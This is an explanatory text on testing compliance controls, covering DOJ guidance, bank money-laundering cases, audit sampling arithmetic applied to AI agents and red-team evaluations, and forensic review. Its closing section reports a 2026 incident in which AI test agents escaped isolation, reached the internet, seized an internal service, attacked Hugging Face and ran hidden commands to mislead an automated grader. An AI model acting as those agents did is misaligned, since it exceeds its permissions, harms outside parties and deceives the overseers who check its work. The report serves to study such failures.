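Resources help explain why a control operates well or badly, but they don't show whether it operates well. The lawyer might have far too little time and still review all 600 invoices properly for a quarter by working weekends. An auditor who tested that quarter would find no deviations, but a prosecutor would be right to worry about the next one. A control can also fail when resources are ample, for example if a company hires six lawyers who approve everything without reading it.

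Prosecutors start with a violation, while auditors can choose transactions at random. Prosecutors rarely see a neglected program at a company where nobody was caught, or a good program that stopped a bribe. This makes it difficult to learn from their cases how much compliance programs help.

For example, suppose prosecutors handle twelve bribery cases, ten at companies with poor programs and two at companies with good ones. If there are 100 companies of each kind, the rate of cases is five times as high at companies with poor programs. But if there are 1,000 companies with poor programs and 200 with good ones, the rate is 1 percent in both groups, and the good programs seem to make no difference. Prosecutors couldn't tell from the twelve case files which situation they were in.

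These rates concern outcome effectiveness, which is whether violations are fewer than they would be without the control or program. Neither of the auditor's tests measures this, because the lawyer could carry out a well-designed approval perfectly at a company where nobody would have paid a bribe anyway. A drop in bribes after the company introduced the approval rule wouldn't be enough to show that the rule worked, either. If bribes fell from six a year to two, but fell just as much at a similar company without the rule, perhaps because the government replaced some corrupt customs officers, then the rule probably had little to do with the drop.

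### The hindsight argument

When a bribe comes to light, it is tempting to conclude that the compliance program failed. The argument goes like this:

1. A program that works prevents the crimes it is meant to prevent.
2. This program was meant to prevent bribery.
3. An employee paid a bribe.
4. Therefore, the program did not work.

The U.S. Department of Justice does not require a compliance program to prevent every crime. It tells prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself show that a program was ineffective, and that no program can prevent all crime by a company's employees. The Sentencing Guidelines apply the same standard. Auditors likewise seek reasonable, not absolute, assurance.

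The Department also says that if the program uncovered the bribe in time for the company to correct the problem and report it, prosecutors should treat that as a strong sign that the program was working. By this reasoning, the bribe can count against the program if someone outside the company found it instead.

A weaker argument, that a bribe is some evidence the program failed even if it is not proof, is harder to dismiss. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies have good programs and 20 have poor ones. Over five years, one in twenty companies with good programs has a bribery case, compared with one in five with poor programs, so each group produces four cases. Someone who knows only that a company had a case should raise their estimate of the chance that its program is poor from 20 to 50 percent, which is a big change but still leaves the question open.

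A single bribe is much weaker evidence about a compliance program when the company is very large. In a hypothetical global company, employees attempt 100 bribes a year. A good program stops each attempt with a probability of 95 percent, and a poor one with a probability of 50 percent. Even with the good program, at least one bribe will get through in more than 99 years out of 100. A prosecutor therefore learns almost nothing about which program the company has from the fact that there was a bribe, but can learn a great deal from the number of bribes, since about five a year get through the good program and about fifty through the poor one.

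This supports the Justice Manual's instruction to consider how widespread the misconduct was, how long it lasted, and how many employees took part and at what level. The instruction also addresses the worry that the Department's position lets a company blame every crime on a rogue employee, because that excuse is less believable when many employees took part or when one of them runs the division.

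### Cosmetic compliance and the evidence on outcomes

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec argued that the law encourages companies to build programs that only look effective. In many fields, from environmental law to employment discrimination, US law reduces a company's liability if it has an effective internal compliance structure. Courts and regulators have trouble judging whether a structure is effective, but they can easily check for a code of conduct, a training course and a compliance officer. A company can therefore get much of the legal benefit just by putting those in place.

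Krawiec also thought that the lawyers and consultants who advise on compliance help define what the law requires, and gain when it requires more of what they sell. She found little evidence that compliance structures reduced misconduct. She thought the likely results were too little deterrence and a lot of money spent on programs that do not work. Her criticism is broader than calling one company's program a paper program, because it implies that rewarding compliance programs makes paper programs more common.

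One reply is that giving companies no credit for compliance programs may be worse, because they may then look less for crime by their employees. Jennifer Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that a company that looks for such crime will find more of it and can then be liable for what it finds. Krawiec could accept this and still object that companies get credit even for programs that don't look for crime.

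The Department's guidance partly answers that objection. A prosecutor who follows it will ask for audit findings, denied budget requests and examples of deals the compliance staff stopped, which are harder to buy than a code of conduct. But companies can learn to produce these too. Internal auditors can test only the controls they expect to pass, giving the company a thick file of favorable results. Prosecutors would have to ask how the auditors chose what to test.

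Hui Chen was the Fraud Section's compliance expert when it wrote the 2017 guidance. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), she and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argued that companies often measure their programs by counting activity, such as the share of employees who finished a training course, without finding out whether it had any effect. An employee can finish a course without learning anything. A signed statement that she has read the policy may help the company dismiss her later, but it doesn't show that she understood it.

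In defense of these companies, effects are hard to measure. If a company discovers two bribes one year and one the next, the difference could easily be chance, or the second year's bribes could be better hidden. Activity is easy to count, and the count can at least show that a course didn't help because nobody took it. A reasonable compromise would be to measure whether employees apply the training, for example by giving the purchasing clerks doubtful invoices before and after it and seeing whether they stop more of them.

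A few researchers have tried to measure effects on violations directly, and their results differ. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, compared companies' ethics programs with their violations of workplace safety law and found no sign that the programs reduced violations. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used data from a large provider of hotlines for reporting suspected wrongdoing. Companies whose employees made more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and pay less in government fines.

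Neither study was an experiment. A company may introduce an ethics program because it has a bad safety record, which would make the program look useless even if it helped. Employees may report more at companies that are already honest, and that honesty could explain the results credited to the hotline. Fines and lawsuits also measure only the violations that someone discovered. Still, Stubben and Welch's result is a good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news. Perhaps unsurprisingly, a hotline people use seems to do more good than a program that merely exists. Overall, there is little evidence that compliance programs reduce crime, and not enough to conclude that they don't.

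### Morgan Stanley and 54 training sessions

In April 2012, the Department announced that Garth Peterson, a former managing director in Morgan Stanley's real estate business in China, had pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal accounting controls. Peterson had persuaded Morgan Stanley to sell part of a Shanghai office tower to a shell company. He told colleagues that a Chinese state-owned enterprise owned the company, but the owners were Peterson, a Chinese official and a lawyer. The price gave them an immediate paper profit of more than $2.5 million.

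The Department declined to take action against Morgan Stanley and explained its reasons in unusual detail. Between 2002 and 2008, the bank trained groups of its staff in Asia on anti-corruption policies 54 times. It trained Peterson on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act seven times and reminded him to comply with it at least 35 times.

These numbers show that one part of the program, the training, operated. They are little evidence of whether the bank's other controls could stop an employee who ignored the training. Peterson's seven sessions and 35 reminders make it hard to believe that he didn't know the rules. When prosecutors decide whom to charge, that is a good reason to blame him more and the bank less. But Chen and Soltes warned that evidence that helps to hold an employee responsible does not necessarily show that the program prevents crime.

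The Department also said that Morgan Stanley's compliance staff regularly monitored transactions, audited employees and business units at random, tested for illicit payments, and investigated new business partners. This is much closer to what an auditor would want, but the announcement gives no numbers. A reader can't tell how many transactions the staff examined, how many deviations they found, or how often they checked who really owned a buyer. The ownership check would have been the most relevant, because Peterson's scheme depended on a lie about ownership.

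The decision may still have been right. The case against the bank concerned one senior employee who had deceived his colleagues, and the bank reported the matter voluntarily and cooperated. Prosecutors also saw evidence that they did not publish. But the decision only weakly supports the idea that a company can prove its program works by counting training sessions.

### TD Bank and the transactions nobody monitored

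TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, becoming the first US bank to admit conspiracy to commit money laundering. It agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to settle the Department's case and to accept a monitor for three years. Banks must have a program to detect money laundering, including software that looks for suspicious patterns in customers' transactions. The Department said parts of TD Bank's program appeared adequate on paper.

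The bank had deliberately excluded several kinds of transaction from its monitoring software, including all domestic automated transfers between accounts at different banks and most checks. As a result, about $18.3 trillion in transactions, 92 percent of the bank's total volume, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023.

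This was mainly a design failure. The software could have worked perfectly on every transaction it received and still missed the other 92 percent. An auditor would have had to start from a list of all the bank's transactions, not from the software's alerts, to find the gap, as with the split fee that never reached the lawyer.

The bank also had operating failures. One network deposited large amounts of cash at its branches and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000 and identify the person who makes them. That rule was sound, but the employees left the person out of the reports. In another scheme, five employees issued launderers dozens of cards, which were used to withdraw money from cash machines in Colombia.

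The Department's question about resources probably comes closest to the cause. TD Bank's executives did not want the budget to grow from year to year, even as profits and risks increased, and the bank postponed or canceled improvements to its monitoring. Regulators and the bank's own internal auditors repeatedly warned about the problem, but the bank did not fix it for years. Hindsight is much less of a concern here than in the Morgan Stanley case, because prosecutors could point to warnings the bank had received while the laundering was still going on.

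One could also argue that the gap was a failure of implementation. If a bank's policy is to monitor all transactions for suspicious activity but its software receives only 8 percent of the volume, the bank has not implemented the policy. If the approved design is instead the software's configuration, the software worked as designed. An auditor therefore has to decide which document counts as the design before he can say which test the bank failed. He should be suspicious if the bank cites the policy when he asks about design and the configuration when he asks about operation, because the program could then pass both tests with 92 percent of the money unmonitored.

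## How many clean transactions show that a control operates

An auditor with a complete list of a company's transactions must still decide how many to examine. A few dozen clean cases may be enough to show that a lawyer usually approves invoices on time, but showing that an AI agent almost never makes an illegal payment may take tens of thousands. Even a sample that large is weaker evidence if the reviewer misses violations or the payments are closely related.

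### Attribute sampling

In attribute sampling, an auditor examines part of a group to estimate how often a yes-or-no event happens. The auditor first defines which event counts as a deviation. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published jointly with the federal inspectors general, gives the example of an invoice that no authorized person has approved and initialed. For the purchasing agent, the auditor might count every payment to an intermediary that left the bank before the lawyer approved it. An approval she gave on time without opening the file would not be a deviation, so the sample would measure only whether she approved payments on time.

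The population is the set of items he wants to draw a conclusion about, here the quarter's 600 payments to intermediaries. He must sample from a list that includes all of them, because a sample of the lawyer's approvals would miss any payment that never reached her. He also has to choose a sampling unit. If the agent pays five invoices in one transfer and the lawyer must approve each invoice, the unit should be the invoice.

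The tolerable deviation rate is the highest deviation rate at which auditors would still rely on a control. The PCAOB suggests that 5 percent or less may be reasonable if they plan to rely heavily on the control and have no other test of it, and 10 percent or more if they will rely on it less or have other evidence. For compliance audits, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2011) tells auditors to tolerate a rate of 5 to 10 percent, but to choose the sample size on the assumption that they will find no exceptions.

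Finally, the auditor decides how much risk of a misleading sample to accept. The sample may make a good control look bad, and he then wastes time on extra tests that usually show nothing was wrong. It may also make a bad control look good, so that he relies on a control that fails. Auditors choose the sample size mainly to limit this second risk, typically to 5 or 10 percent. A 5 percent risk corresponds to 95 percent confidence.

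All of this assumes that the sample is representative, which *Audit Sampling* (2017), the guide of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, defines as free from selection bias. An auditor who pulls files from a drawer by hand may favor the thin ones without noticing, so letting a computer pick is safer. The PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily count a missing file as a deviation. Otherwise a company could improve its results by losing its worst files.

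### The formula for a clean sample

Suppose the lawyer is late with a fixed probability, the rate, on each invoice. The chance that n randomly chosen approvals are all on time is (1 − rate) multiplied by itself n times. The auditor wants this chance to be no larger than his accepted risk when the rate is at the tolerable limit:

(1 − rate)ⁿ = risk

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

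n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − rate)

With a tolerable rate of 5 percent and a risk of 5 percent (95 percent confidence), n is 58.4, so he needs 59 clean approvals. (The PCAOB uses 60 in its example.) At 90 percent confidence he needs 45. For low rates at 95 percent confidence, the rule of three approximates n as 3 divided by the rate. It also gives the highest rate consistent with a clean sample, which is about 3 divided by n.

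One late approval raises the number to 93, because a lawyer who is late 5 percent of the time has just under a 5 percent chance of being late at most once in 93 approvals. Derks (2024), in *Benchmark against Appendix A (AICPA 2017)*, checked the AICPA's tables of sample sizes against his own software and got the same 59 and 93. In the same tables, an auditor who expects a deviation rate of 2 percent needs 181 items, and one who expects 3 percent needs 361, because it is hard to tell a rate of 3 percent from one of 5.

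He has to choose between samples of 59 and 93 before he starts. If he examines 59, finds one late approval, and then examines 34 more in the hope that they are clean, he gives a bad control two chances to pass. A lawyer who is late 5 percent of the time would pass this two-stage test about 7.5 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent. GAO says that expanding a sample after seeing the results is generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for it.

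The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many trials a tester needs to certify, with 90 percent confidence, that an AI system controlling a simulated robot fails less than 5 percent of the time. The tester needs 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail, the same four numbers as in the AICPA's tables.

"95 percent confidence" means that a control at the tolerable limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time, not that a control that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good. Imagine 100 companies, 90 with lawyers who are late 5 percent of the time and ten with lawyers who are never late. If passing requires 59 approvals with none late, about four of the 90 would pass, along with all ten others, so roughly three in ten of those that passed would have a bad control. An auditor who has other reasons to distrust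 a control should want a larger sample.

### Applying it to the 600 approvals

Auditors commonly sample 25 items. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* and its companion table for 10 percent risk, both from the AICPA guide, show that 25 clean items support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9 percent at 90 percent confidence, or below 11.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the auditor finds 25 of the lawyer's approvals on time, the lawyer could still have been late with about 50 of the 600.

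With 59 clean approvals, he can say that fewer than 30 were late. Strictly, he needs only 56, because each approval he checks is one fewer that could be late. This correction matters little when the sample is a small part of the population, so a company with 60,000 invoices from intermediaries does not need a sample a hundred times larger, as many people expect.

If he examines 60 approvals and one is late, the limit rises to 7.7 percent. This is above the tolerable rate, so he shouldn't rely on the control as he had planned, though one late approval doesn't prove that the control is failing.

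The PCAOB also wants the sample to cover the whole period. The lawyer approves about 46 invoices a week. If she was away for three weeks in May and nobody replaced her, about 138 approvals are suspect, and a sample taken only from June would contain none of them.

A more basic problem is that a 5 percent tolerance may be far too generous for legal compliance. The PCAOB warns that risk levels from other fields don't necessarily suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests. Applying audit tolerances to legal compliance calls for the same caution. An auditor can tolerate 30 late approvals partly because he will also test the accounts themselves. A regulator who has only the approvals might want to be 95 percent confident that fewer than six were late, which would take 235 clean ones. The same confidence that none were late would take 570 clean approvals out of the 600.

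### Rare and grave violations

Five percent of the agent's 40,000 payments is 2,000. No regulator would tolerate 2,000 payments to sanctioned parties, so the tolerable rate for actual violations has to be much lower.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| The process violates less than once in 20 payments | 59 |
| Less than once in 100 | 299 |
| Less than once in 1,000 | 2,995 |
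| Less than once in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| This quarter's 40,000 payments include fewer than four violations | 21,085 |
| This quarter's 40,000 payments include none | 38,000 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests that give a model requests it ought to refuse. One widely used set has 520 requests. A model that fails once in 100 requests would pass all 520 only 0.5 percent of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails once in 1,000 would pass them all 59 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 95 percent of the time. Kaur concludes that tests of this size work well for common failures but are nearly useless for rare ones.

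The 95 percent confidence standard is arguably arbitrary, and Kaur suggests basing the standard on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose a regulator thinks an agent is equally likely to violate the law once in 10,000 payments or once in 20,000. If approving the agent at the higher rate would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying it at the lower rate, the regulator should wait until the lower rate is 100 times as likely as the higher one. That takes about 92,000 clean payments, more than two quarters' worth. The result is only as good as the estimate of harm, but the regulator at least has to state that estimate.

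### An ongoing process and a finished quarter

Both claims use the same failure rate, since once in 10,000 payments is four times in 40,000. It takes about 30,000 clean cases to support the claim about the process, meaning the agent and its safeguards as they will go on working, but only about 21,000 to support the claim about a finished list of payments.

Suppose exactly four of the 40,000 payments on the finished list are violations. If the auditor checks 21,085 at random, slightly more than half, each violation has about a 47 percent chance of going unchecked. The chance that he misses all four is about 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47, or 5 percent. Each check also leaves fewer payments that could be undetected violations, and if he checks all 40,000 correctly, no uncertainty about the list remains.

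The process will keep making payments after the quarter ends. Even if the auditor checks all 40,000 of the quarter's payments and finds no violations, he can conclude only that the process violates less than about once in 13,000 payments. A process with a somewhat lower rate could easily get through a quarter without a violation by luck.

A prosecutor looking into last quarter's payments needs to know about those payments, while a bank deciding whether to keep handling the agent's transfers needs to know about the agent's payment process. Past payments help the bank only if that process stays the same. At 40,000 payments a quarter, the agent takes nearly ten weeks to make 30,000. If the developer replaces the underlying model every two months, no version will make enough payments on its own to support a claim about the process. The company could count earlier versions' payments too, but it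 would need some reason to think that the new model behaves like the old one.

The process can also change because the company trusts it. Suppose the company lets the agent pay an intermediary without the lawyer's approval once she has approved ten of its proposed payments without finding a fault. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticizes rules of this kind because ten clean trials can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. It also points out that the ten trials measure how often the agent fails under review, while the company needs to know how often it will fail without review. More trials under review would not solve this second problem.

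Even an agent that fails only once in 200 actions has a 99.3 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended ones.

### When the reviewer misses violations

A payment that looks clean may be a violation that the reviewer didn't recognize. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes that an auditor can miss an error in a document he examines, even if he examines every document.

If the reviewer misses half the violations, a process that violates once in 10,000 payments will appear to violate once in 20,000. The auditor then needs about 60,000 payments that look clean instead of 30,000. For a tolerable rate of 5 percent, he needs 119 instead of 59. In general, he divides the sample size by the share of violations the reviewer catches.

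For the finished quarter, doubling the sample gives about 42,000 payments, more than the 40,000 that were made. Even if the reviewer read them all, the chance of missing all four violations would be one in 16, or about 6 percent, so a single reading could not support the claim at 95 percent confidence. A second reviewer would help. If each independently misses half the violations, together they miss a quarter, and both need to read only the same 28,000 or so payments. But two people with the same training will probably be misled by the same convincing contract, in which case the second reading adds less.

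To use any of these corrections, the auditor has to know what share of violations the reviewer misses, whether the reviewer is a person or an AI. The auditor can find out by mixing known violations into the files and counting how many the reviewer catches, although invented violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Violations that come in clusters

The formula also assumes that each payment's result is independent of the others, which is often wrong for software. Suppose the purchasing agent works through invoices in runs of 20, and early in one run it wrongly concludes that the lawyer has approved everything from a certain broker. It may then repeat that mistake for the rest of the run, but make no mistakes in another run that starts fresh.

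An auditor who picks 50 runs and examines all 20 payments in each has looked at 1,000 payments, but has learned much less than he would have from 1,000 unrelated ones. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of payments per run, and ρ (rho) is how strongly results within a run are correlated, from 0 for unrelated payments to 1 for runs that are entirely good or entirely bad. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 payments provide about as much evidence as 95 independent ones.

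If all 1,000 transactions are clean, treating them as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent for the violation rate. Using the effective sample size of 95 instead gives about 3 percent. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rule of thumb and recommends a model in which each run has its own violation rate. The beta-binomial, a common model of this kind, gives a limit of about 1.7 percent with the same correlation. The two limits differ by a factor of almost two, but both are more than five times as high as the one that ignores clustering. The auditor also has to estimate the correlation ρ, which is difficult without ever having seen a violation.

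He can avoid much of the problem by sampling payments instead of runs. If the quarter's 40,000 payments came from 2,000 runs, 1,000 payments picked at random would come from about 800 of them. This sample needs no correction for a claim about the finished quarter, because every set of 1,000 payments was equally likely to be picked, however the violations are spread across runs. A claim about future payments is harder to support, because all the runs share one model and one set of instructions, so a single bad change could affect every run next quarter.

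Anyone who reports a clean result should therefore say what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic, which reported that its AI model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, but the published figures don't include how many of those were harmful. That number would have been more useful, because users receive individual responses.

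### Counting opportunities to violate

Most of the 40,000 invoices are for things like paper, freight and electricity, and paying them raises no legal question. The agent had nothing to refuse, so these payments are no evidence of whether it refuses illegal ones. A test of refusal should count only opportunities to violate, meaning cases in which the agent could have broken the law.

If 40 invoices called for a refusal and the agent refused them all, those 40 clean cases support the claim that its failure rate on such invoices is below about 7 percent. Someone who counted all 40,000 payments as clean cases would instead report a failure rate below one in 13,000.

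A regulator who wants to know how much illegal money left the company can still reasonably ask about violations per payment. But that rate depends on what share of the invoices conceal bribes. If the agent fails on 7 percent of opportunities, it will commit about three violations in 40 opportunities. If the company then expands into a country where one invoice in 50 conceals a bribe, the same agent will face 800 opportunities a quarter and commit about 56 violations.

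Opportunities also differ in kind. Of the 40 refusals, 38 might concern sanctioned names and only two bribes. With only two clean cases, the failure rate for bribes could be as high as 78 percent. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one mix of cases puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur also compared the prompts in two popular safety tests with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent deliberate attacks.

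The opportunities are hard to count in practice. A random sample of 1,000 payments would contain only one of the 40 on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none. Someone has to search for the opportunities, and will find the obvious ones more easily than a bribe hidden behind a plausible consultancy contract. If the agent also fails more often on the subtle cases, a count based on the obvious ones will overstate how reliable the agent is.

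### Random, targeted and whole-population testing

The auditor doesn't have to pick payments at random. He can choose the suspicious ones, or have software check every payment.

| Method | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | An upper limit on the rate of deviations or violations in the whole population | A claim that there are none, unless the sample is nearly the whole population |
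| Targeted selection | A finding that particular payments were improper, and some reassurance about the risks he targeted | An estimate of the rate among payments he didn't examine |
| Whole-population check | An exact count of whatever the software can recognize, for every payment on the list | Any claim about payments missing from the list, or about facts missing from the records |

If four of the 600 payments to intermediaries are bribes, a random sample of 60 has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. An auditor who knows the business can improve those odds by picking the 60 payments with the vaguest contracts, the roundest sums or the newest intermediaries. If each bribe has a 75 percent chance of being picked, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. But if the people paying bribes know what the auditor looks for, they can write detailed contracts for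 unrounded sums such as $9,140, and the sample may include no bribes at all.

GAO says that a targeted selection supports a conclusion only about the items tested, and that auditors should generally use statistical sampling to test compliance with the law. If an auditor finds six bribes among the 60 most suspicious of 600 payments, he can't infer that 10 percent of the 600 are bribes, because he chose those 60 for looking suspicious. GAO's rule may be slightly too strict about clean results. If a search would probably have found a bribery scheme had there been one, finding nothing is evidence against a scheme, though it doesn't show how common bribes are. But it is hard to know how good the search was. As Kaur argues, testers need to try their method on a system known to have the fault before they can say how strongly a clean result counts against it.

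The PCAOB says that an auditor who can't justify accepting any uncertainty from sampling has to examine all the data, but that this is seldom the case. Its standard dates from 1983, when examining everything usually meant reading paper. Software can now compare all 600 approval times with the bank's payment times in seconds, so there is little reason to sample for late approvals. It can also compare all 40,000 payees with the sanctions list. Neither comparison catches an approval she gave without reading the request or a sanctioned party using another name.

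For the purchasing agent, it makes sense to combine the methods. Software checks the timing of all 600 approvals. A person then reads the 60 most suspicious files and a random 59 of the other 540, looking for approvals that the lawyer should have refused. If both groups are clean, the auditor can say that he found nothing wrong in the 60 and is 95 percent confident that fewer than 27 of the other 540 were wrongly approved, provided that the person reading the files missed nothing. He should not report 119 clean files out of 600, because readers would take that for a random sample and infer an error rate below about 2.5 percent, when the random files only support a limit of 5 percent.

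## Forensic review of suspected failures

An auditor who samples the lawyer's approvals takes most of the files at face value. If an approval is dated May 14 and the bank sent the money on May 15, the auditor counts the approval as on time. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work when something suggests a document is false.

A forensic review starts from a suspected failure or an actual incident. The examiner tries to establish what happened, why, and how many similar cases there are. There is no fixed sample, because each finding determines where the examiner looks next, and every record is treated as possibly false until independent evidence supports it. This is slow and expensive, so a company can review one doubtful payment this way but hardly 40,000.

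### From a doubtful payment to a finding

Suppose the company's bank asks in October about $38,000 that the purchasing agent paid to a licensing consultant in May. The bank has learned that the account that received the money belongs to a licensing official's brother. The company's file looks in order. It contains a contract, an invoice and the lawyer's approval, entered the day before the payment.

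To preserve the records, the examiner first copies the agent's log, the payment database, e-mails and phone messages before the people involved learn of the review, and he has the company switch off automatic deletion. He also notes who could have changed each record. Stopping the agent prevents further bad payments but may erase information it holds only while running, so he copies that information before stopping it if he can do so quickly.

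He then puts the events in order, which can be difficult when records use different time zones. An approval at 10:00 New York time comes half an hour after a payment at 14:30 London time, although it looks much earlier.

Next he compares records from independent sources. The monthly approval report agrees with the payment software, but the software produced the report, so the agreement proves nothing. The airline's records are more useful because they show that the lawyer was on a flight without internet access when someone entered her approval.

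The examiner reads the documents before interviewing people, so that he can recognize an answer that doesn't fit them. The lawyer's assistant admits entering the approval from her account and blames pressure from the sales director. No record contained that explanation, but the assistant has an obvious reason to blame someone else, so the examiner looks for the director's messages to check the claim.

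He also looks back for similar cases, such as other approvals entered while the lawyer was traveling and other payments to the same account. A look-back mostly finds cases that resemble the first one, so this search would miss a bribe that the lawyer herself had knowingly approved from her own desk.

Finally, the reviewer decides what kind of failure occurred. If the rule let any employee in the legal department approve payments, the design was at fault. If the design required a security key that only the lawyer would hold, but nobody issued it, the company failed to implement the design. If the lawyer had the key and lent it to her assistant, the control failed in operation.

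### Root causes and repairs

A root-cause analysis looks for conditions whose removal would have prevented this case and others like it. The assistant's actions explain how the payment went through, but a new assistant would face the same backlog and the same sales director. The analysis could keep going back, as far as the decision to do business in that country at all, so it makes sense to stop at causes the company can reasonably change.

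Companies may also end their analysis too early, at a cause that doesn't reflect badly on anyone senior. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask who took part in the analysis and whether it identified systemic problems. If the sales director helped write it, it will probably trace the failure no further than the assistant. Prosecutors also ask whether a vendor involved in the misconduct went through the company's normal selection process. The process may need to change if the consultant passed it, but if he skipped it, the examiner has to find out who let him.

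The Department also wants to know why the company missed earlier opportunities to detect the misconduct, and what it has done about that. Those missed opportunities may require a separate repair. A new security key would stop the assistant from approving payments, but the company would still need to find out why nobody answered a clerk who had questioned the consultant's invoice in April.

Repairs also need testing, and an outside monitor can do some of it. Standard Chartered accepted a monitor in 2012, when it settled a case with the New York State Department of Financial Services over transactions for Iranian clients. The monitor examined how the bank searched its transactions for signs of money laundering. According to the regulator's August 2014 order, the detection rules contained numerous errors, and the software had failed to flag high-risk transactions for review. As at TD Bank, the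 failure was mainly one of design. Standard Chartered hadn't noticed the problems because it had tested the system too little before and after installing it. The bank paid another $300 million.

### False audit reports in Gujarat

A forensic examiner also has to consider that earlier auditors may have filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested for this in Gujarat, India. The state required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

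The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random share of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

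One mismatch between an auditor's reading and a technician's would prove little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. But that variation would sometimes make the auditors' readings higher than the technicians', and it would not make the auditors' readings cluster just below the limit. An examiner at the company with the purchasing agent could look for a similar pattern, such as many invoices just below an approval threshold.

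Incompetence is an unlikely explanation too, because some auditors worked under both systems and reported more accurately under the new one. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurement together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. It is also easier to check a smokestack again than to check whether a consultant passed on part of his fee. Still, the results are a good reason to ask who chose and paid an auditor before relying on a clean report.

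### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

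OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing records. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on July 19. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the same account with that service and the name of an OpenAI system. Because each company had collected its evidence separately, the matches were strong evidence that they were investigating the same incident.

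OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to one of the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. The fixes had not changed what led the agents to look for other routes.

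### What the outside reviewers could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of them already in the first set. These transcripts contained the agents' written reasoning and actions. The reviewers also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they estimate that their transcripts cover just over 90 percent of the agents' activity there.

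Some of the records were false. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they looked for ways to mislead it. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious experiments, but the reviewers can't rule out better-hidden ones.

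OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This can be consistent with the reviewers' finding, because an intact log can still be misleading. If an agent makes a tool return false output, for example, the log may correctly record that output. Similarly, the software in the purchasing example correctly recorded an approval from the lawyer's account, but she hadn't given it.

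Agents could also have changed or deleted message records before OpenAI copied them on July 20, because by July 19 they had gained enough control over the system to do so. Wijk and colleagues think this probably didn't affect their evidence much, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts of the agents' activity on July 19.

The reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The reviewers checked what they could, but admit they might not have noticed if the model had deliberately misled them.

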